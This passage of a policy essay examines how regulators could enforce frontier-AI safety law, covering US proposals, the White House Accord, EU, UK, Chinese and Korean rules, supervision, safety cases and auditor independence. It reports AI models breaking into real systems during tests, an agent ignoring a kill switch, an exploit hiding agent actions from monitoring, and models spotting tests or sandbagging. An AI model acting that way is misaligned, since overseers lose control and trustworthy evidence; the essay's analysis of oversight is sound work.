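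Suppose an evaluator finds on a Monday that a model already in public use gives effective help with a biological weapon. Under ARI's blueprint, an official could stop access that day and defend the order in court afterwards. Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluator might report on Thursday, and the model could stay available until Commerce had prepared its case and a judge had ruled, unless the developer withdrew it voluntarily. If the evaluator turned out to be wrong, the developer would have lost several days of business under ARI's blueprint and possibly none under Anthropic's proposal.

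Anthropic's proposal would also prevent any federal department other than Commerce from ordering a developer to stop releasing a model. That clause alone would not have prevented the June order to the company, because Commerce issued it. Requiring Commerce to go to court might have prevented it, depending on whether the bill also overrode the export rules.

Many of the triggers in the table require the authority to show that a model is dangerous, which is what it is least able to judge. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill mostly avoids this by requiring developers to take part in a testing programme before release, so officials would only have to show that a company had not taken part. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain a working way to slow down or shut down their systems or pay up to $2 million a day, and officials could check for this before any emergency. Tom's Hardware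 reports that an OpenAI agent failed to respond to a kill switch and that staff had to stop it manually, so a written assurance that a switch exists would not be enough.

ARI would have developers write the conditions for stopping into their own safety frameworks, which would have to meet federal minimum standards. If the company and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would pause until they resolved the dispute. The delay would hurt the company, giving it a reason to produce evidence. But a mistaken regulator could also hold up a product just by objecting.

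The RAISE Act 2.0 would introduce daily fines in New York of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. PYMNTS calculates that a repeat violation could cost $90 million over 30 days. Over a year, the fines would come to about $1.1 billion, comparable to the EU's. Daily fines suit a withheld report better than a skipped pre-release test, because a company can't run that test once the model is released, and a court would have to decide which day the breach ended.

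The same bill would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, even one with no product on the market. Each developer would need an annual outside audit, and state-licensed examiners would assess its safety practices. A senior officer would have to certify the developer's filings, which gives investigators someone to question if a filing is false. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that supports the bill, told StateScoop that outside researchers looking into the Hugging Face incident had limited access and only a few days.

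Private examiners have a conflict of interest if the companies they examine pay them. Anthropic's proposal would allow such payment as long as it did not affect the examiner's independence. ARI's proposal would start with only government examiners and add accredited private ones once there were enough of them. Developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, and the government would cap the share of an examiner's revenue that could come from any one developer. In the last phase, each developer would have two private examiners for each type of risk, one it chose and one the government assigned.

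A federal law could also weaken the state laws. The draft that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were discussing would override state AI laws, so California and New York might lose their penalties before New York had collected any. ARI would instead let a company satisfy a state requirement by meeting a federal one, but only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well.

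According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. They will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress.

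### The White House Accord

Trump's alternative is a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) The law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, keep an internal team that makes sure the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee both the team and the auditor.

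In early December, the companies and the White House agreed on dates for setting up the system, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce its internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. The White House statement, as Reuters summarised it, gave no deadline for completing a first audit and did not require anyone to publish one.

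A signatory to the Accord that misses a deadline breaks no law. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He also created a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. But El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* points out that nothing the administration had released by early October gave the task force a role in enforcing the Accord. The Accord suggests only that it may make sense to turn its commitments into law "over time".

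Authorities can still hold a company to the Accord indirectly. If a company falsely announced in January that it had hired an auditor, the FTC or a state could treat the announcement as deceptive, and California could seek a penalty under SB 53 if the statement concerned the management of catastrophic risk. A company that copied the Accord's commitments into its published safety framework would have to keep them under both state laws. A company that missed the deadline and admitted it would probably face nothing worse than bad publicity and White House disapproval, although the White House has the export rules as leverage.

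Crowell & Moring warns that the signatories' promise to meet regularly to set standards may also raise antitrust concerns. Private plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

### The case against a central regulator

Some critics of the proposals think disclosure is enough for now. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A company can revise its own framework in weeks, while an agency may take years to replace an obsolete rule, and in the meantime developers would have to spend effort complying with it.

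A second objection is that a regulator would have too much discretion. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* criticised an early version of the RAISE Act for letting the state's Attorney General, rather than elected legislators, decide what counted as an "unreasonable risk". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul similarly wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the legislature then brought it closer to California's law. The objection has less force against the final Act, which mainly holds companies to their own frameworks, but it applies directly to the RAISE Act 2.0, under which DIGIT could limit a developer's computing whenever it thought this necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.

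If a single agency misjudged a model, every developer and user in the country would bear the consequences, whereas if New York made a mistake, California could still take a different approach. The few companies the agency oversaw would also have a strong incentive to win over its staff. Trump objects on economic grounds, writing in September that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

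The usual objection to relying on disclosure is that it does not strengthen a weak safety framework. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups argue that the government should set binding standards, because companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary. The events of June also weaken the objection about discretion, since officials took two models offline without a central AI regulator or published criteria. ARI presents its blueprint as a replacement for such improvised action, but it would be a replacement only if Congress also restricted the older powers. Otherwise, a developer could satisfy the new regulator and still receive an export order from the Department of Commerce.

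### Britain, China and South Korea

Britain has no law that sets safety duties for frontier models. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models from leading developers, often before release, under voluntary agreements. It cannot demand access, fine a company that declines, or delay a launch. Two other British regulators can impose heavy penalties, but under laws that are not about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The data-protection regulator can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover and order it to stop processing personal data, and the communications regulator can impose fines of up to 10% under the Online Safety Act.

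In China, the state can act before a service reaches the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Under Article 19, authorities can inspect a provider, which must explain its training data and algorithms and give technical help. Article 21 applies the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information to most breaches. Where those laws have no penalty, officials can, without suing first, warn the provider and order a correction, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The Measures mainly address illegal content, privacy and discrimination, and they do not cover a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to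 the public in China.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is closer to the European and American laws. Article 32 applies to developers of systems above a compute threshold, which the government set at 10^26 operations. They must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. If the ministry suspects a breach, Article 40 lets it demand documents and enter the company's premises. The European Commission has no such power of entry under the EU's AI Act. The ministry can then order the company to stop or correct the violation.

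The fines are tiny by comparison. Article 43 caps them at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry can fine a company for breaching the safety duties only after the company has disobeyed an order. The ministry also announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

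## How can a regulator find out what a developer is doing?

A regulator cannot punish a skipped test or stop a dangerous model if it never hears about either. Anyone can read a developer's published documents and try the models it sells. Most of the rest is out of sight:

- models that the company uses but has not released
- test results that it has not published
- near misses, when something went wrong but did no lasting harm
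- weaknesses in its security and safeguards
- departures from its own safety framework

A company's most capable model may not be available to customers. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates leading developers' models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had seen internal data. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looked only at the released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

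Sometimes the developer itself doesn't know that a safeguard has failed. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that a filter against chemical and biological misuse had had a gap for eleven months before anyone noticed, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other mishaps from the same disclosure, including agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. The public knows about these mishaps because Anthropic published them, and might not have found out about the same mishaps at a less candid company.

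### Reports and incident notices

A regulator can learn from required reports which risks a company considers serious and how it tests for them. But the company picks the tests, the level of detail and, under the state laws, much of the framework that officials will hold it to. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the document as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, the framework contains no promise about internal use that officials could enforce.

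In the earlier example of the skipped outside tests, the developer's report could describe its in-house tests at length without mentioning the promise of outside ones. An official who compared the report with the framework would notice the omission, but neither document would contain the engineer's memo warning that the tests were too easy. California lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can later compare the two versions.

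An incident notice can cover only the incidents a company has found. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found them. It had an AI agent search about 141,000 test transcripts, and the agent found three incidents. In August, staff gathering transcripts to share with METR came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Nothing suggests that Anthropic had hidden the fourth incident, but staff found it because they were preparing records for an outside organization.

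The company also decides how to explain an incident. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from this explanation. In its own September assessment, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. A notice can report the facts correctly but explain them wrongly, so a regulator would want the transcripts too.

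### Questions and interviews

A regulator can ask a developer targeted questions to learn what its report leaves out. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and the company answered more than two dozen of their questions.

The company can still answer narrowly. If asked whether outside experts tested the model, the developer in the example might reply that "external experts contributed throughout development", which would be true if one of them had commented on a draft. The regulator would do better to request a list of every planned test, with the date, who ran it, and the reason any were dropped. It is much easier to prove that an entry in such a list is false than that a phrase is misleading. Officials can also check the answer against any invoices and emails they can obtain.

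Interviews are useful because the official can follow up at once. A bank supervisor might ask how a manager became comfortable with a decision, and learn that nobody had really examined it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unpublished evidence from interviews, internal documents and written answers. But a company can choose who attends an interview, prepare them, and send a lawyer along. An official who picks the interviewees, sees them separately and also talks to former staff is more likely to find contradictions. The European Commission cannot compel interviews under the AI Act, so it has to rely on volunteers.

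### Whistleblowers, customers and public tests

An employee can report something that no official knew to ask about. The AI Office's whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports, and since August 2026 EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. California forbids developers to retaliate against staff who work on catastrophic risks and report them, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Companies can legally weaken these protections by restricting who sees sensitive documents, because a tip about a memo that only three people have read is hard to keep anonymous.

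Some whistleblowers raise general concerns rather than report a specific breach. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and said that the companies were not being nearly careful enough. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes his view that the problem lies in the companies' culture, deeper than specific rules or laws. A regulator can't fine a company for its culture, but a warning from someone in his position would be a good reason to ask for drafts of the safety reports. A tip that names a document is more useful, because the regulator can demand that document and see whether the company hands it over.

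Businesses that build on a model often use it more heavily than any official would, so they may notice that a safeguard has stopped working, or that the model answers questions that, according to its documentation, it refuses. But they see only the released product, and they depend on the developer they would be complaining about. The developer might also fix the problem only for the customer who complained. Similar complaints from several unrelated customers would be hard to dismiss, so a regulator has good reason to log them centrally.

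Public tests let anyone compare models, but a company can train on published questions or submit a specially tuned version. Testing the version on sale with new, secret questions would expose both tricks. The model itself may be a bigger problem. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has found its models sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, either because people instructed it to or of its own accord.

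It isn't clear whether reasoning about what a test is looking for makes models appear safer or less safe than they are. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned this way respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better scores still tended to behave better in real use. The scores may therefore be a fair guide to which of two models is safer but a poor guide to how often either will misbehave.

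### Outputs, weights and records

An evaluator with access only to a model's outputs sends it questions and reads the answers. Deeper access can include the model's weights, which evaluators can retrain to find out the most the model can do. It can also include records, such as test logs, internal messages and lists of running models.

| What the regulator wants to know | Outputs only | Weights and records |
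|---|---|---|
| Does the released model help with a weapon? | Often, if the questions are good | Yes, and what it could do without safeguards |
| Does it behave differently when tested? | Hints at most | Logs of real use allow a comparison |
| Is the company using an unreleased model? | No | Computing logs and model lists would show it |
| Did the company run the tests it promised? | No | Test logs and contracts would show it |
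| Could someone steal the weights? | No | Security records and an inspection would help |

Many safety duties concern what a developer did. The developer's records are more useful than its model's weights for checking those duties, because nobody can tell from the weights whether the developer skipped a test.

Examining records and code can also reveal flaws that questioning the model probably would not. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an exercise in July and August 2026 in which METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI. The two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting safeguards in use, but the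 evaluators had not verified this.

OpenAI closely controlled the visit. It had the researchers escorted on site and gave them devices that never left the building. It received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators were not free to reveal whether it had redacted anything. Companies have reason to be cautious, because a visitor could take valuable secrets to a rival. Someone who hacked a regulator's systems might find the secrets of several developers at once.

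### When outputs are enough

Access to outputs is cheaper and safer, so it would help to know when it is enough for a regulator. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) proved exactly when it is enough for one kind of scheme. A company pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence from a menu. The licence lets it earn an amount that depends on its model's test results, up to a cap. The regulator wants a menu that gives every company with a compliant model a licence worth having. Every company with a failing model should expect to earn no more than its fee, and so stay out.

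Such a menu exists if and only if the set of failing output patterns is convex, meaning that every random mixture of failing models also fails, and closed, meaning that the set includes its own boundary.

Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse more than 75% of dangerous biology requests and more than 75% of dangerous hacking requests. Model A refuses all the biology requests but only 60% of the hacking ones, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. A company that owned both could send each request to one of them at random. It would then refuse 80% of each kind and pass without improving either model.

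The simplest case shows why no menu can solve this problem. In this case, a licence's value depends on the answer to one randomly drawn request, and the fee is €10 million. Under some licence, the owner of A expects to earn €9 million and the owner of B €10 million, so neither has a reason to enter. A company using the mixture expects the average, €9.5 million, and also stays out. A company with a single model that honestly refuses 80% of each kind of request complies, but its outputs are exactly the same as the mixture's, so it also expects €9.5 million and stays out. Any licence that paid this company more than €10 million on average would also have to pay the owner of A or B more than €10 million.

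The regulator can avoid this problem only by changing the rule. It could count every mixture of failing models as failing. With equal numbers of the two kinds of request, it would then have to require an average refusal rate above 87.5%, because a model that refuses 75% of one kind and all of the other averages exactly that. This would shut out the honest company, which scores 80%. If the regulator instead required an average above 75%, the honest company could enter, but so could A and B, despite their 60% scores. Singh and colleagues warn that checklists, where a model must pass every item, typically have this problem.

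In a test of a working version on software that identifies birds in photographs, the fee was 15 units and the licence's value was capped at 250. The model that relied less on misleading backgrounds received a licence worth the full 250, while the non-compliant model never recovered its fee.

The proof assumes that a company knows how its model behaves, cares about expected profit and cannot recover the fee in some other way. A frontier developer that profits from using a model internally may not meet these assumptions. The tests must also reflect how the model behaves in real use, which is doubtful if the model can detect a test. The result applies only to rules about outputs, so it doesn't help with stolen weights, skipped tests or unreleased models. None of the AI laws in force ties the value of a licence to test scores in this way.

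### How unpublished evidence changed an outside judgement

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public.

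Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But the withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same rating but trusted the monitoring more. That difference would matter for the next model. If strong monitoring keeps the risk low, a somewhat more capable model may be safe under the same monitoring. But if the models are safe mainly because they can't yet do much harm, every increase in capability puts the rating in doubt.

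The reviewers still worked solely from Anthropic's own internal report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

METR had much more to work with in November, when it used 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic report for not adequately supporting its conclusion about the same risk. Careful reading of a report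 can reveal a weak argument, but judging whether a company has crossed its own threshold requires data.

Anthropic redacted a good deal of the November findings. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, adding to the risks that worry METR. A regulator with a legal right to the material could read it without making it public.

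### Continuous supervision

Most assessments of AI risk centre on the public release of a single model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was broader and covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally and let METR study. METR (2026) concluded in June that reviewing a whole company at regular intervals was much more promising than checking one model at its release.

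Bank regulators monitor large banks all year round. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. A large bank sends daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly figures to its supervisors, who spend most of their time reading them and meeting the bank's staff. The supervisors mainly check whether the bank manages its own risks well. Now and then they examine one subject in depth, especially if they suspect the routine reports are misleading.

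The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission permanently bases inspectors at every nuclear power plant, where they can walk around and watch the work. An AI supervisor might not need staff based at the company, because it could receive most of the evidence electronically. British bank supervisors generally work from their own offices rather than at the banks.

For a frontier developer, the routine data might include a list of every model in internal use, the number of alerts from the monitoring system, and any tests postponed or dropped. In the running example, the missing outside test would show up in the next monthly return. In a deeper examination, the regulator might repeat a test whose result looked surprisingly good. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes that the law forbid companies to train models above a compute threshold unless they submit to supervision.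 Supervisors could then learn about new capabilities before the public did and see how developers were using AI in their own work.

Since 15 October 2026, Anthropic has voluntarily given six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and it has no veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Amodei compared such evaluators to bank supervisors, whom a bank cannot dismiss. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs also objects, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that six people will struggle just to keep up with the documents.

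Supervision on this scale is expensive. At the Federal Reserve's 2014 staffing levels, supervising five developers would take 75 to 100 people who worked on nothing else, roughly two to three times as many as the AI Office had for AI safety in July 2026. The developers would usually pay through a levy, as they will in New York, and would also lose staff time to meetings and requests. Wills warns that companies may not know in advance what will satisfy a supervisor with wide discretion, and that an overcautious supervisor could hold back useful products. Officials who work closely with a company may also grow too deferential to it, a form of regulatory capture.

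Companies can still hide things. Banks make staff use company email and phones so that supervisors can read the messages, but employees can avoid this by talking in person. Supervisors can't read everything, so they rely on summaries that the company prepares. At a developer with hundreds of millions of transcripts, they would also rely on the developer's search tools. Anthropic's first search missed an incident that the company was trying to find.

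Even inspectors on site can miss a serious danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. They were working on the lid after an inspection that the regulator had pressed for and the operator had tried to postpone. The cavity had taken years to form, and resident inspectors had been at the plant the whole time. The operator later acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly given the regulator false information, and paid $28 million.

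## How can a regulator judge safety when the developer knows more?

The operator of Davis-Besse hid facts from its regulator, but concealment was not the only problem. Later inquiries found that in 2000, two years before workers discovered the cavity, an inspector had access to a photograph of rust-coloured deposits on the reactor lid but did not understand what they meant. Engineers also widely assumed that leaking acid would dry into fairly harmless crystals on the hot lid.

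A regulator of AI developers can fail because the developer knows something the regulator does not, because the regulator has the facts but cannot interpret them, or because nobody knows the answer yet.

| What is missing | In the example of the skipped outside tests | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that the developer holds | The company withholds the engineer's memo | Compulsory requests, whistleblowers, penalties for concealment |
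| Skill to interpret the facts | An official has the test results but cannot tell whether the tests were too easy | Specialist staff, auditors, a written argument from the developer |
| Knowledge that nobody has | No one can say whether a model that recognises a test will behave the same way in use | Research, safety margins, a rule on who bears the doubt |

Giving an official more test reports will not help if the official cannot interpret them. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If the companies don't know how much harder monitoring is becoming, threatening them with a fine will not produce a better answer.

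### Specific rules and broad principles

A precise rule is easier to enforce than an open-ended duty like Article 55. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a rule that developers must evaluate models under a set protocol with a principle that models should be safe and secure. A developer that has run such a protocol may stop looking for dangers it leaves out, and nobody can write a good protocol for a danger that isn't yet understood. The principle covers new dangers, but the regulator has to judge what "safe" requires each time.

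The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that specific rules take more work to write than broad principles but less to apply, so they are worth writing when the same situation comes up often. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and their methods change from one model to the next, so a detailed rule on testing might apply only a few dozen times before it was out of date. A deadline for reporting incidents does not go out of date in the same way, so legislators can set it at 72 hours and leave it unchanged.

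Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers follow them, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. Of the seven assumptions they list behind this advice, the shakiest is that regulators are better at assessing whether a company's practices are adequate than at setting detailed rules. Criticising a plan is usually easier than writing one. But they also assume that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information, and a regulator short of both may be unable to do either job and would then probably accept whatever the company proposed. Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong. Legislators who adopt the principles but don't fund the close oversight leave developers to decide what the principles mean.

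### Making the developer argue its case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into four parts. The developer states an objective, such as keeping a risk below a certain level, and argues that the system meets it. The developer also gives evidence for each step of the argument and states the conditions under which the argument holds.

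A safety case must explain why passing the developer's tests makes the system safe enough, so a list of tests alone does not qualify. If the developer shows that it followed its own safety framework, it must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

Industries such as energy and transport adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics argued that companies required only to follow design rules had little reason to look for other dangers. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

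The reviewer of a safety case assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. If the law in the earlier example had required a convincing safety case before release, the company would have had to explain why in-house testing was enough, instead of the Commission having to argue that it wasn't. An unconvinced official could have refused to allow the release without proving that the model was dangerous.

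Neither the EU nor the two American states go that far, though the EU's Code of Practice comes closest. Its signatories must give the AI Office a report on each model that justifies why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and describes the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. But they don't need the Office's approval to release the model, and the Commission must still establish a breach before it can fine anyone.

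Some safety objectives are impossible to check from a system's track record. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer has to show that its system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Even if no such event ever happened, 95% confidence that the system met this objective would require about 30 million years of use. The developer therefore has to argue from what the model can and cannot do, and someone at the regulator has to understand the argument.

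### Finding a weak step

Suppose the developer in the example wants to offer its model to anyone with an account. Its objective is to show that the model would not give an untrained person meaningful help in making a biological weapon. It divides the work into five stages and submits this argument:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model gives little help with stages 1, 2, 4 and 5 | It scored 41% on an in-house test, and the company's danger threshold is 60% |
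| The model gives little help with stage 3 | Staff judged that stage 3 takes hands-on laboratory skill, which a chatbot cannot teach |
| If the model did try to help, a filter would stop it | The filter blocked 99.5% of 10,000 dangerous requests |

An official who knows no biology can still see that stage 3 is the weak step, because the company tested the model on the other four stages but offers only an opinion about this one. The official can ask who gave the opinion, whether anyone tried to prove it wrong, and what result would have changed the company's mind. If nobody tested stage 3, the argument is incomplete, whether or not the stage turns out to be dangerous. The company could supply the missing evidence by giving some untrained volunteers the model and others only a search engine, then comparing how well they do on a harmless task that needs the same skills.

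The official can also check the other claims without a biologist. If a filter blocks 99.5% of requests and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through, someone who tries 500 different wordings has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The official should ask how quickly the company notices repeated attempts. A score of 41% means little without a comparison. If trained biologists average 45% on the same test, the model is nearly as good as they are and the 60% threshold is far too lenient, which is roughly what the engineer warned in the memo.

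A specialist would still find flaws that this official could not, such as test questions that leave out the difficult part of a stage. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, that critics think these cases create a false sense of assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence either way.

The critics have a good example in the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. The manufacturer had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% unclassified, and the officials responsible accepted the work, even though counting those hazards required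 no knowledge of aircraft.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A regulator without enough specialists can rely on outside auditors. But companies usually choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client.

Environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat worked this way when Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested an alternative, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required certain polluting plants to have a yearly audit. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for two years. In one group, 240 plants went on hiring and paying their own auditors. For the other 233 plants, the researchers changed several things at once:

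- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians returned to a random 20% of the measuring points to repeat the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the reported readings sat just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it broke the standard. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly under the new system, so the difference came from the system rather than from which firms took part. Plants under the new system also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest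 plants.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody can say exactly how much each one contributed. Applying them to AI developers would also be harder. In Gujarat, a technician could check an auditor's work by putting a probe in the same chimney and comparing the reading with a legal limit. Someone checking an AI auditor could rerun a test to confirm the score, but would find it harder to confirm that it was the right test. Paying auditors for accuracy requires a known correct answer. And if only three organisations can do the work, developers and auditors will soon get to know each other even under random assignment, although a developer still could not dismiss an auditor it disliked.

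### Auditing frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits in which independent experts with deep access to non-public information check a company's safety and security claims. The audits would cover the whole company, including the models it uses internally and how it makes safety decisions. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, so they have some interest in a large market for audits.

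The paper sorts audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" by how much the auditor takes on trust. Level 1 is the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. Level 2 is the paper's near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more internal information and rely less on what the company tells them. A level 4 audit could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. A regulator that receives an audit today should therefore assume that a determined company could have fooled the auditor.

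Auditors also need a standard to audit against. Brundage and colleagues suggest the company's own stated policies, the applicable regulations and industry best practice. But a company's policies may be vague, and companies largely create industry best practice, so an auditor could honestly conclude that a company meets every standard and still know little about whether its model is safe. The paper partly addresses this by letting auditors set their own criteria and measures rather than just confirm those the company picked. It would also have audit findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a major change to the model.

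To check the auditors, the paper proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, with the government approving its standards. It is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. The Board's inspectors found that in 46% of the company audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The Board tends to select riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But AI auditors may well do worse at first, without the detailed standards and century of practice that accounting has.

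Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, companies to have less opportunity to shop for a friendly auditor, and people to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. ARI's proposal is the closest of the American ones to the Gujarat system, with a common fund and government-assigned examiners. The White House Accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor, the arrangement that produced the 7% figure in Gujarat.

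### The AI Office's staff

Even good audits need regulator staff to read them and decide what to do. The Commission puts the AI Office's safety staff at 38, and press counts are close to that. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays the New York Times' figure of about 40. If a dozen companies offer models with systemic risk in the EU, that is about three people per company, a fraction of what the Federal Reserve assigned to each of its largest banks.

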